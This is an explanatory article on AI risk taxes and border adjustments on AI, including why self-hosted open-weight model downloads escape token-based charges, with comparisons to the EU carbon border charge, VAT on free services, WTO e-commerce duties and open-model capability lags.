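# Open-Weight Model Downloads and Border Charges on AI Risk

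## What is an AI risk tax, and what would a border adjustment add to it?

An AI risk tax is a tax on developing, selling or using artificial intelligence, set according to the harm the government expects the activity to cause other people. A border adjustment is a charge on imports equal to the tax that domestic suppliers of the same product pay, often with a refund on exports. A government that considers the tax soon has to consider the border adjustment too, because customers can buy AI from a foreign company about as easily as from a domestic one. As of October 2026, no country appears to have either in force for AI.

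### Taxing a harm

An AI risk tax is a corrective tax, meant to make whoever causes a harm to others pay for it rather than to raise revenue. The English economist Arthur Pigou set out the idea in 1920. A factory that pollutes a river pays for its wages and fuel but not for the damage to the fishery downstream, so it produces more than it would if it bore the full cost. A tax equal to the damage makes the factory pay that cost too. The factory need not close, because its owner can keep the production that is worth more than its full cost and drop the rest.

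The harm from AI is largely a matter of chance, so the tax rate has to reflect that chance. AI companies measure and bill use in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Suppose, for illustration, that each million tokens of some kind of use carried a one-in-two-billion chance of an accident that would cost other people $1 billion. The expected harm, and therefore the corrective tax, would be 50 cents per million tokens. A business that gains 80 cents per million tokens after paying its supplier would pay the tax and continue. A business that gains 30 cents would stop, as it should, because its gain is smaller than the expected harm. The obvious weakness is that nobody has a reliable figure for the probability, and expert opinion on the chance of an AI catastrophe varies enormously.

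Besides accidents, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists other harms that AI can impose on people, including higher water and electricity bills near data centres, lost jobs, misinformation, weakened cybersecurity and catastrophic risk. Faivre and Cen doubt that a tax suits all such harms, and name privacy loss and discrimination as poor candidates.

### What the government would count

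One possible base for an AI risk tax is training compute, the computing work that goes into making a model. The developer would pay once, before anyone uses the model. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel of the Tax Policy Center object that such a tax discourages the training that makes models better, and that its base shrinks as training grows more efficient. A finance ministry would see both as defects, but for someone who thinks that more capable models are the danger, less training is the purpose of the tax.

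A tax on tokens would instead be based on use. Providers already meter tokens, which makes collection fairly easy, but the count is a crude guide to harm, since a million tokens can go into spam, legal research or an attack on a hospital's network. A government could also take a share of what AI companies earn from sales in the country. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested a 3% levy of this kind. His levy would be a percentage charge, so it would come to nothing when the price is zero. A token tax is a per-unit charge, a fixed sum for each token whatever the price. The distinction matters a great deal for models that developers give away, but hardly at all for companies that bill every customer.

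### The token taxes of 2026

Most of the token taxes that politicians and business people proposed in 2026 address AI's effects on workers and are not AI risk taxes. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, wants a fee on companies' AI use to pay for a worker-protection plan. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo proposed a 10% surcharge on token bills, roughly the rate of employers' payroll tax, and would hold the money for displaced workers. Bill Gates backed a tax on tokens and robots, saying the present tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The academic case is also economic. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, recommend surcharges on inference (running a trained model to get answers from it) as a remedy for AI's economic risks, which they distinguish from the capability risks that safety research has concentrated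 on.

The difference in purpose changes the design. In *The future of tax policy*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2026) aim to replace revenue that governments will lose as wages shrink, without slowing investment. They therefore favour token taxes on consumers and would exempt sales between businesses. That exemption makes little sense in an AI risk tax, since a company's use of a model can harm outsiders as easily as a household's can. Purpose also affects how much is lost when a tax drives customers to an untaxed supplier. A fund for laid-off workers would receive less money, whereas with an AI risk tax the government would lose the money and the risk would continue as before. Economists call such a shift leakage, meaning that taxed activity moves to a place, or takes a form, that the tax does not cover.

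The most useful example of a rate comes from the American investor Mark Cuban, who proposed on X in May 2026 a federal tax on commercial AI providers of less than 50 cents per million tokens. Basu (2026), in *Billionaire Mark Cuban Says Crypto's Biggest Players Now Want More Regulation*, reported his estimate that the tax would raise about $10 billion a year and could grow 30 to 100 times over a decade. Even at the full 50 cents, raising $10 billion would require 20 quadrillion taxed tokens a year. According to Digital Today, a Korean technology outlet, Cuban would exempt open-source models and inference on personal devices to limit the burden on innovation.

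His reasoning was more corrective than most, because he argued that the charge would push companies to save computation and so reduce strain on the power grid. But he did not present the 50 cents as an estimate of harm from accidents or misuse, so it is only a number of realistic size.

The percentage that a charge of 50 cents per million tokens would add depends on the price of the model. Data from the corporate-spending platform Ramp, published by Fortune (2026) in September, put the effective price that American businesses pay at 68 cents per million tokens, down from $1.15 in March. The charge would have added 43% to the March price and would add 74% to the later one. At the top of the market, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon will cost $20 per million output tokens from 1 December 2026, according to the price list that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog (Willison). The charge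 would add 2.5% to that price.

### When only domestic sellers pay

Suppose a country taxes its own AI providers 50 cents per million tokens, and sellers pass the whole tax on to their customers. Before tax, a domestic company and a foreign company both charge 68 cents per million tokens, and a second, less efficient foreign company charges $1.00.

| Seller | No tax | Tax on domestic sellers only | Same tax with a border adjustment |
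|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | $0.68 | $1.18 | $1.18 |
| Foreign, equally efficient | $0.68 | $0.68 | $1.18 |
| Foreign, less efficient | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.50 |

The less efficient foreign company charges 47% more than the domestic one before the tax and 15% less after it. A customer who switches to the foreign company buys the same number of tokens and creates much the same risk but pays no tax, and the domestic company loses the sale.

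Critics raised this objection to Cuban's proposal at once. Dave Friedman, who writes on Substack, argued that a tax on domestic providers amounts to a subsidy for foreign inference, and that American companies would increasingly send their requests to providers outside the United States. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, called the proposal a tax on American companies that would make foreign models more attractive, and added that the government would have to build a system to track everyone's AI use.

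The arithmetic supports them, but how many customers would switch depends on the size of the tax relative to the price. A company that runs bulk work at 68 cents per million tokens has a strong reason to change supplier over 50 cents, while one that pays $20 for a leading model has little, especially if it would have to send confidential documents abroad.

The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) summarised Friedman's other complaints. Mandarin text takes two to three times as many tokens as the same content in English, so a flat rate per token charges some users more for reasons unrelated to harm. Providers also write their own tokenisers, the software that cuts text into tokens, and could reduce the count without changing the service. These are good arguments against using the token as the unit of tax.

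Friedman's point about prices is weaker against an AI risk tax. He estimated that token prices fall about 200-fold a year, so a fixed tax would soon dwarf the price. In the Ramp data, the prices businesses pay fell much more slowly, by about 41% in six months, though the mix of models they buy also changes. More importantly, a corrective tax rate depends on the harm, not the price. If tokens become cheaper but the harm per token stays the same, the tax should stay the same, even if it is several times the price.

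A simulation by Leonard Wossnig of University College London bears directly on the foreign-inference objection. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country, with the United Kingdom in mind, that buys its AI from a foreign owner. The government takes 10% of the value that AI earns inside the country. When Wossnig reduced the share of AI computers located in the country from 100% to 20%, the levy raised about 3.7% of national output in every case.

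As Wossnig acknowledges, the line is flat by definition, because the levy applies to sales to British customers whether the server is in London or Oregon. The 3.7% figure assumes, for illustration, that the AI owner's surplus profit is about 13% of national output. When Wossnig let the foreign owner in the model supply less AI in response to the levy, output fell to about 78% of its untaxed level, although revenue kept rising with the rate up to 40%, the highest that Wossnig tried.

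Even so, the exercise shows that the dispute depends on whose location the tax follows. Friedman and Luckey are right about a tax that follows the seller's location, but their objection is much weaker against one that follows the customer's, provided there is a sale in the country to tax.

### What a border adjustment adds

A border adjustment turns a tax on domestic sellers into something close to a tax on domestic customers. In the last column of the table, every seller's price rises by 50 cents, and the domestic company is again the cheaper of the two unequal rivals.

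The European Union already has a charge of this kind on carbon. Power stations and heavy industry in the EU must hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and governments feared that steel and cement production would move to countries with no such cost. A 2023 regulation, in full effect since January 2026, requires importers of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity to pay for emissions too.

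The importer, not the foreign factory, files a declaration once a year, stating the quantity of goods and the emissions from making them. It needs authorisation from its national authority. The emissions figures come either from measurements at the foreign plant, which an independent verifier checks, or from default values that the EU publishes. The importer then buys and hands in one certificate per tonne of carbon dioxide, at a price that tracks the EU allowance price. It may deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin.

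The full charge on 100 tonnes of steel would be €16,000 if each tonne of steel produced two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the carbon price were €80 a tonne. Importers will owe the full amount only from 2034, because the EU still gives its own producers some free allowances and reduces the import charge to match. Importers of less than 50 tonnes a year of most of these goods owe nothing. Exporters get no refund.

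A charge on AI bought from abroad would also need someone to declare the purchase, something to measure and someone to pay. A paid service has all three. The customer could declare its purchases, or the foreign seller could register and collect the charge, as foreign companies already do for value-added tax on digital services sold to European consumers. The invoice shows the tokens or the sum paid. A charge based on training compute would be much harder to apply, because the foreign developer would have to disclose the compute and the tax authority would have to spread it over every token sold.

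Export refunds are also harder to justify for AI than for most products. They rest on the assumption that the harm stays with the foreign user, but someone could use an exported model to launch a cyberattack on the country that gave the refund.

No AI risk tax exists yet, and neither does a border adjustment for one. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) surveyed AI tax proposals in May and found them vague. At that point, nobody had formally introduced an AI tax bill in the US Congress. Representative Greg Casar of Texas has since proposed a token-tax bill, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* post. The closest measures that governments have adopted have rates that don't depend on how dangerous anyone thinks AI is. Virginia's legislature approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use, which Faivre and Cen describe as apparently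 the first of its kind in the United States, and the United Kingdom has charged 2% on certain digital revenues since 2020.

### Hosted and self-hosted use

So far we have assumed that AI is sold, which is often but not always true. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The weights and standard software are enough to run it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually from a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face that hosts weights.

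In hosted use, the model runs on a seller's computers and the customer pays for it. In self-hosted use, the user downloads the model and runs it on computers they own or rent. In his blog post *The end of free tokens*, the software developer Douwe Osinga divides the field into closed-hosted, open-hosted and open-local. The first two categories belong together for tax purposes because each involves a sale.

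Suppose a law firm wants to use a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. If the firm pays a company to run the model, there is a price, a token count and an invoice. If it downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, it gets the same answers but pays only for hardware and electricity. Cuban would deliberately exempt personal devices. It is unclear from the reports whether his exemption for open-source models also covers companies that sell hosted use of them, though these companies bill customers like any other provider.

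## Why does a downloaded model escape the border charge?

A border charge on AI applies to AI bought from abroad, but someone who downloads a model's weights hasn't bought anything. Suppose a law firm needs a billion tokens a month from DeepSeek's model. Every paid service charges 68 cents per million tokens, and the government has an AI risk tax of 50 cents per million tokens with a matching border adjustment. The firm can get the model in three ways, and only two of them bring in any tax.

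### Three routes for one model

The simplest route is an account with DeepSeek. The firm sends its requests to servers in China, and DeepSeek bills it $680 a month. The border adjustment adds $500. Either the firm or DeepSeek could declare the purchase. "Border" is slightly misleading, because tax officials would work from company accounts and no customs officer would be involved.

Alternatively, a hosting company in the firm's own country downloads the weights, loads them onto its machines and sells access. The firm pays $680 for the same answers, and the hosting company owes $500 under the domestic tax. The border adjustment doesn't apply because the seller is domestic. The weights crossed a border free and undeclared, but the government loses no revenue because it taxes every token the hosting company sells.

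The firm's own staff could also download the weights from a model hub and run them in the firm's server room. The firm then pays nobody for AI, and DeepSeek probably never learns that it has a new user. If the government's estimate of harm is right, a billion tokens a month still cause $500 of expected harm, but there is no bill to add the tax to.

| | Paid service from DeepSeek | Domestic company hosts the weights | Firm runs the weights itself |
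|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm buys | Tokens from abroad | Tokens from a domestic seller | Hardware and electricity |
| Who receives money for the AI | DeepSeek | The hosting company | Nobody |
| Who could declare it | The firm or DeepSeek | The hosting company | Only the firm |
| What officials could count | Tokens on the invoice | Tokens on the invoice | Nothing outside the firm's own machines |
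| Tax on a billion tokens | $500 | $500 | $0 |

The routes differ mainly in whether anyone sells tokens, and much less in where the computers are. A cloud company that rents machines to a self-hosting firm bills it for machine hours, and no one can tell from the hours how many tokens the machines produced or whether they ran a language model.

The token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose depends heavily on a seller. They would add a percentage to the provider's token bill, and the cloud company whose machines run the model would keep its own record of the tokens and report the tax due to the government. A company that runs an open model on its own machines has no cloud company to do this, and Irwin and colleagues list this among the problems researchers still have to solve.

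### What is missing when users run the model themselves

Self-hosting has no price, declared purchase, payer the tax authority can reach, or measure of use, all of which both paid routes provide.

The most obvious reason is that the file is free, so a charge set as a percentage of its price raises nothing. A government could get round this by assigning the model a value, and the prices hosting companies charge for access to the same weights would be a fair guide.

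The missing declaration is harder to replace. Steel arrives at a port on a particular day, and the importer files papers for it, as the EU's carbon border charge requires. A model file has no comparable moment of arrival, because model hubs can keep copies on servers in many countries and the law firm's download may come from a machine in its own city. In that case the import happened earlier, when the hub copied the file to that machine, perhaps before the firm had heard of the model.

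*A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026), a report for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, lists the practical difficulties of charging customs duty on anything sent electronically. Officials would have to identify the product, set its value, decide when it was imported and determine its country of origin. Origin could be especially hard to settle. If a French company trains DeepSeek's weights further on French legal texts and publishes the result, it is unclear whether a Belgian user who downloads it has imported a Chinese model or a French one.

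One download can also supply a whole country. A university can put the file on its own server, and a consultant can carry it to clients on a drive, so nobody else needs to import it.

It is also unclear who would pay. DeepSeek earned nothing from the download, and it may have no office or bank account in the taxing country. The government has some leverage over the paid service, because it could block payments to a foreign seller that refuses to register. It has no equivalent threat over weights that are already public, and even DeepSeek could not recall them. Only the users are within reach, and the tax authority does not know who they are. Under the carbon border charge, by contrast, officials start with a list of authorised importers.

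Finally, nobody outside the firm can see how much it uses the model. The software that runs the weights can count tokens, but the count stays on the firm's machines. Irwin and colleagues worry that even commercial providers could overcharge customers while reporting fewer tokens to the government. Officials can compare a provider's return with its customers' invoices or the cloud company's records, but a self-hosting firm has no counterparty, so they have only the firm's own figure.

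This matters because the harm depends on use. If two people each download the same file once, one might try it on 10 million tokens and delete it, while the other runs 100 billion tokens through it for a marketing business. At 50 cents per million tokens, they should pay $5 and $50,000, but an outsider who sees only the downloads can't tell them apart.

### What a per-unit charge can repair

A per-unit charge is the usual way to tax a product with a zero price, and it works well in some cases, such as a free account with a foreign chatbot company. The company still runs the model, counts the tokens and knows roughly where its users are. If a user uses 2 million tokens a month, a charge of 50 cents per million makes the company liable for $1, which the tax authority can collect as it would from a paid service.

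Excise duties have long worked on this principle. A distiller generally owes duty on gin it gives away as well as gin it sells, because the duty depends on the quantity of alcohol. But the tax authority can enforce the duty only because distillers need a licence and must account for what leaves the warehouse.

Self-hosted use has no equivalent of a warehouse where officials can count goods. A per-unit charge would be an improvement in principle, since the law firm would owe $500 a month instead of nothing, but the government would still have no declaration, list of users or independent count. It could require every user to report, but that would be a tax on running models, which would apply equally to domestic and foreign weights and depend on its own enforcement.

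Charging per download instead of per token does not solve the problem either. A $500 fee per copy would equal one month's tax for the law firm, but it would be a hundred times too high for the person who ran 10 million tokens and a hundred times too low for the marketing business. The government would also still need to know who had downloaded the model, and the download counts that hubs publish do not identify anyone.

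### Free supplies and value added tax

Tax authorities have dealt with missing prices before, most often with value added tax (VAT). In the EU, a supply is normally taxable only if it is directly linked to something the supplier receives in return. That need not be money, so barter can be taxable.

VAT law does tax some gifts. A shop that reclaims the VAT on its stock and then gives some of it away may have to account for tax as though it had sold the goods. This exception prevents consumers from getting goods on which nobody has borne VAT. The exception would be hard to extend to a foreign developer that never reclaimed VAT in the EU and publishes its weights for commercial reasons, such as winning customers for its paid services.

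Italy has tried another approach, treating free social network accounts as taxable barter. Its tax authorities argue that users give their personal data in exchange for the accounts. According to Mondaq's *Taxable Barter-like Transactions Involving IT User Data?*, Italy began proceedings against Meta, LinkedIn and X and assessed about €1 billion in VAT.

The EU's VAT Committee, which gives non-binding advice on technical questions, had already considered the idea in 2018. It concluded that such services are not taxable as long as the platform offers every user the same conditions, however much data each person provides. Italy asked the committee to reconsider because some platforms now adjust what users get according to the data they agree to share.

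The European Commission replied in November 2025 with a working paper that separated three situations. If everyone gets the same service whatever data they share, the exchange is generally not taxable. If the platform removes features from people who share less, there may be a direct link between the data and the service, but officials would have to examine each case and put a value on the data. If the platform also sells a subscription, its price might serve as a guide to the value of the free version, depending on what subscribers pay for. Someone who pays only to avoid personalised advertising has not bought the same thing that the free user receives.

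Valuation may be the weakest part of Italy's claim. Il Sole 24 Ore's *La Ue tende a escludere il presunto scambio tra dati utenti* points out that, apart from limited exceptions, EU case law bases the tax on what the supplier actually received, so long as it can be expressed in money. Officials generally cannot substitute a normal market price. The same rule would prevent a tax authority from using hosting companies' prices to value free weights for VAT, though a new law on AI could allow it.

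Italy's claim is unresolved, and no court appears to have ruled on it. In a related opinion in November 2026, an advocate general of the EU's Court of Justice argued that a social network is not free if people must hand over personal data to use it, as Baldari (2026) reported in *Un Social network non può dirsi "gratuito" se è obbligatorio fornire*. The opinion does not bind the judges, and even if they adopt it, it would not settle how much the user paid.

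A complete victory for Italy would do very little about downloaded weights. A social network collects data for as long as a person uses it, whereas a developer that publishes weights often collects nothing. Some developers ask for a name and an email address before they release the file, but everyone who complies gets the same file, and the Commission considers that situation generally not taxable. In any case, VAT on the value of an email address would amount to pennies and would be unrelated to the harm the model might cause.

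### Customs duties on discs and downloads

Customs officials faced a similar problem when software came on tapes and discs. They could value a shipment by the disc, worth a few dollars, or by the program on it, worth perhaps thousands. In 1984 the customs valuation committee of the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), allowed countries to count only the disc's value if the importer could show the two values separately. The WTO later took over the decision, and countries can still choose whether to apply it.

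On a $10,000 program that arrives on a $5 disc, a 10% duty is 50 cents if officials value only the disc and $1,000.50 if they value both. The decision covers "data or instructions", so it would fit weights on a hard disk quite well. It excludes semiconductor media, which seems to leave out the flash memory in most modern drives. The choice matters little for free weights, because customs value normally depends on what the buyer paid. Either method would produce a duty on the drive and none on the model.

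A downloaded model does not even arrive on a disc. In May 1998, WTO members declared that they would continue not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they renewed that promise for most of the next 28 years. The promise was politically important but legally weak. As Jose explains, ministers did not adopt it under any enforceable WTO agreement, so no country could have brought a WTO case solely because another had broken it.

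Members also never agreed on what the promise covered. Some developing countries held that it protected only the transmission, meaning the bits, and left them free to charge duty on the content. That would reverse the 1984 approach, since the carrier would be exempt and the software could be taxed. The United States, the EU and others held that the promise covered the content too, because the bits are worth almost nothing without it. Under an intermediate reading, it applied to products that once came in physical form, such as films, music and software. Model weights would not fit this reading well, because they are a file of numbers and were never traded on disc.

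Indonesia went furthest in testing these limits. In 2018 it created a tariff heading for software and other digital goods delivered electronically, and it is the only WTO member known to have done so. But it set the duty at zero, and it has since promised the United States that it will remove the heading and suspend the related import declarations. Indonesia therefore showed that a government can legally require import declarations for downloads, but not that anyone can collect a duty this way.

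The promise lapsed on 30 March 2026, at the end of a WTO ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. The US trade representative's office blamed Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030 (USTR, *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference*, 2026). According to Jose, the countries disagreed about length, with Brazil and Turkey favouring the customary two years and the United States wanting nearly five. Turkey said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension. But the WTO's General Council ended a two-day meeting in early October without a decision (McLoone, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*, 2026).

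Since 8 May, 23 members have promised not to charge such duties on one another, and 67 members have agreed on a way to bring into effect a wider agreement on electronic commerce that contains a similar commitment. Both commitments cover content as well as transmission, so they would presumably protect a download of weights from one participant to another. Stoel, Wessel and colleagues, trade lawyers at Hogan Lovells, expect the lapse to have a limited effect at first, partly because of agreements like these and partly because governments need time to set up a way to collect the duty.

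The lapse matters even less for an AI risk tax. The WTO promise covered customs duties, and a border adjustment on hosted use looks much more like VAT, because domestic and foreign sellers pay the same rate. The EU has charged VAT on digital services from outside the bloc since 2003, and the promise did not prevent it. A country outside the new groups could now put a customs duty on downloaded weights without breaking a WTO-wide commitment, but a percentage duty on a free download would be zero, and nobody would have declared the import.

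### Published weights in the American export rule

The United States ran into the same difficulty when it tried to control exports. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Department of Commerce issued a rule restricting exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, model weights. According to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), companies could not store the controlled weights in countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. They could export them only to organisations headquartered in a small group of close allies, and only under strict security standards.

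The rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, except those whose weights the developer had published. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, on the reasoning that nobody would bother to divert a weaker model when a stronger one was free. Similarly, a customer has less reason to buy access to a hosted model when a tax raises its price and an equally good one is available to download.

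An export control relies on an exporter who knows the recipient and can refuse to deliver, but a developer that publishes weights has no particular recipient to refuse. The department, however, based the exclusion on its judgment that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being, not on the impossibility of control. The exclusion also made little difference in 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of the time, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train and would have fallen below the threshold anyway.

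In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) found that the remaining US controls on AI software were narrow and still applied only to closed-weight models, and argued that many broader controls would be ineffective.

The American rule is only a partial precedent for a tax, because an importing country has less power over the developer. The US government could have tried to forbid American developers to publish their most capable models, though it would have faced a serious free-speech challenge. A country that wants to charge for the use of DeepSeek's weights cannot forbid DeepSeek to publish them.

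## How much AI use could move to self-hosted models?

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly half a year, and small ones that fit on a personal computer can already handle many everyday requests. A large share of AI use could therefore technically move to untaxed, self-hosted models. Cost is the bigger obstacle. The strongest open models need servers that pay for themselves only when the user runs billions of tokens a month, so a tax of 50 cents per million tokens would probably push few customers into running those models themselves. A shift to small models is more likely, because they can run on computers that people already own.

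### How far open models trail closed ones

A customer who leaves a paid service to avoid a tax usually gives up some quality. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that from 1 January to 28 May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best models of any kind. It combines the results of many benchmarks into one index of capability. For each day in that period, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model.

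The four-month lag depends on a lenient definition of catching up. The researchers recalculated the index many times on resampled data, and an open model counted as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch also thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. Some of that difference may come from how the models are tested, since testers often reach open models through hosting companies that may run them badly.

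Government testers have reached similar figures. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, looked only at hacking skills and put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

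More recent results do not show the gap still closing. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its work, includes an October 2026 estimate that the best open model trails by six to seven months on hacking. A September estimate puts the gap at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their figures are not strictly comparable.

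Half a year is a reasonable working figure for the lag between the best closed models and free ones. A law firm that summarises contracts would hardly notice the difference, but a company that pays for the newest model to write difficult software would. The lag also limits how long a tax on hosted use can cover any particular capability, because after half a year or a little longer, users with a suitable machine can probably run a free model that matches it.

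### What fits on which computer

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer normally has to hold all of its parameters, the numbers in its weights, in memory. Developers often publish each parameter at 8 or 16 bits. Users can round it to 4 bits, or half a byte, with some loss of quality. At that size, a model with 1.05 trillion parameters takes about 525 GB, far more memory than any laptop has.

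| Model size | Memory for the weights at 4 bits | What can run it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 13.5 GB | A gaming graphics card with 24 GB |
| 40 billion | 20 GB | A gaming graphics card with 32 GB |
| 120 billion (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b) | 60 GB | A top-end personal computer with 128 GB |
| 1.05 trillion | 525 GB | A server with eight data-centre chips |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,400 GB | Two such servers |

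The server rows assume Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip with 141 GB of memory. A typical server has eight of them. Four would hold the weights of the 1.05-trillion-parameter model but leave almost no memory to run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, so it would not fit on one of these servers.

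The limits for graphics cards come from Epoch AI, which set aside memory beyond what the model's weights need: about 7 GB for 8,000 tokens of the text the model is working on and 2 GB for other software. Some reasoning models now write 20,000 tokens for a single answer, which would take about 15 GB. By the same arithmetic, the larger card could then hold a model of only about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. Users can move part of a model into slower memory or round its numbers further, but Epoch notes that this usually reduces speed or quality.

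Epoch found in August 2025 that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It fitted one trend line to the best models that can run on such a card and another to the best models of any size, then measured the lag between them. The lag was about six or seven months on three measures, including two sets of exam-style questions, and about twelve months on a site where people compare answers side by side.

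This finding is more than a year old, and Epoch warned that developers may tune small models to particular benchmarks. Customers increasingly pay for long tasks in which a model reads files, writes code and corrects its own mistakes. A card with room for 8,000 tokens of text is poorly suited to such tasks, so the lag for them is probably longer.

### How many requests a local model can answer

The most direct evidence comes from *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study that tested whether models running on local machines could answer about a million queries. Half were real prompts sent to ChatGPT. Almost all the rest were reasoning questions in fields such as mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with about 38,500 difficult exam questions. Every query was a single question with a single answer.

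The best local model of 2023 succeeded on 23.2% of the queries, compared with 48.7% for the best of 2024 and 71.3% for the best of 2025. Choosing the best of more than 20 local models for each query raised the figure to 88.7%.

On the ChatGPT prompts, a local model succeeded if another AI model judged its answer at least as good as that of Qwen3-235B, a strong, larger open-weight model. Success therefore didn't require matching the best closed model. The reasoning questions were a stricter test because they had known answers. The best local model succeeded on 88.9% of the ChatGPT prompts but only 64.9% of the reasoning questions. Some of those questions were very hard, since even a combination of three leading cloud models answered only 82.9% of them correctly.

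Reaching 88.7% in practice would also require knowing in advance which model will answer correctly. The researchers chose the model after grading the answers, which a user with 20 models on a laptop cannot do. Even with this advantage, the local models' success rate fell to about 60% in technical fields such as architecture and engineering.

A model counted as "local" may need more memory than an ordinary laptop has. The researchers counted a model as local if it used no more than 20 billion parameters for each token. Many recent models use only a small part of their parameters at a time, which makes them faster but does not reduce the memory they need. The 2025 winner, gpt-oss-120b, qualified under this rule but ran on an Apple machine with 128 GB of memory. Qwen3-4B, which would fit on almost any recent laptop, averaged 49.6% across the four sets of questions, and Qwen3-14B averaged 60%.

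For a tax, however, the study's main limitation is that it counted queries, while the tax would count tokens. A simple question and its answer might take 1,000 tokens. AISI allowed each run of its simulated network attack up to 100 million tokens, enough for 100,000 such questions. If businesses spend most of their tokens on long automated tasks, small models could handle most queries while paid services still processed most tokens. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report similar patterns on two sets of multi-step tasks, but their headline percentages do not include those tasks.

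### Who uses open models now

Open models already have a large share of some markets, mostly as hosted services. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models through one account. Open-weight models produced 69.1% of its tokens in a 2026 snapshot that Tunguz published, excluding models he could not classify as open or closed. OpenRouter's customers are developers who want to switch easily between models, so they probably favor cheap open models much more than the average business does.

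In July 2026, 6.1% of Ramp's customers that bought AI paid for a platform serving open-source and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). This is a share of businesses, not of tokens or spending, so a company that spent $50 trying an open model counts as much as one that moved all its work.

Start-ups fall between the two. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said 20 to 30% of start-ups seeking funding from his firm run open models. About 80% of that group use Chinese models, or 16 to 24% of all applicants, according to ciw.news' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*. Many readers mistook the 80% for a share of all start-ups.

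The OpenRouter and Ramp figures cover hosted use, which the token tax would reach, so they do not measure leakage. Casado's figure may include companies that run the weights themselves, but it does not count them separately. In Ramp's data, a company that downloads a model and rents computers to run it would presumably look like any other customer of a cloud provider.

Still, customers of hosted open models are the most likely to switch to self-hosting if a tax arrives. They have already accepted lower quality, and they can download the same model they now pay for. A customer of a closed model would also have to change models, and it could usually save money sooner by buying a hosted open one. The tax wouldn't add a reason to do that, because both services would owe the same 50 cents.

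### When a server pays for itself

Whether a customer of a hosted open model would gain by running it depends mostly on volume. Self-hosting has a large fixed cost and a small cost per token, while a paid service has no fixed cost and a higher price per token. Let F be the monthly cost of a server and the people who look after it, and c the running cost per million tokens, mostly electricity. The paid service charges p per million tokens and the tax is t. A user who needs V million tokens a month pays F + cV to self-host and (p + t)V to buy. The two are equal when

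V = F / (p + t − c)

and self-hosting is cheaper above that volume.

Suppose a server costs $20,000 a month, the hosted price is $2 per million tokens and the running cost is 30 cents per million. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates for a particular model. Without a tax, the break-even volume V is $20,000 divided by $1.70, or about 11,760 million tokens a month. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens raises the saving from self-hosting to $2.20 per million and lowers V to about 9,090 million, a fall of 23%.

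The tax would therefore change the decision only for users between about 9.1 and 11.8 billion tokens a month, who spend roughly $18,000 to $23,500 a month on hosted AI before tax. Larger users would save money by self-hosting even without the tax. The affected users might be software companies that have built a product on an open model, large customer-service operations, or firms whose programmers leave coding agents running all day. At 100 million tokens a job, the limit AISI set for its network attack, self-hosting would save money above about 118 jobs a month without the tax and 91 with it.

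The law firm that needs a billion tokens a month would pay $1,180 a month at 68 cents per million tokens plus tax, compared with $20,300 to run the same model on this server. It would self-host only if it could use a much smaller machine or cared more about confidentiality than money.

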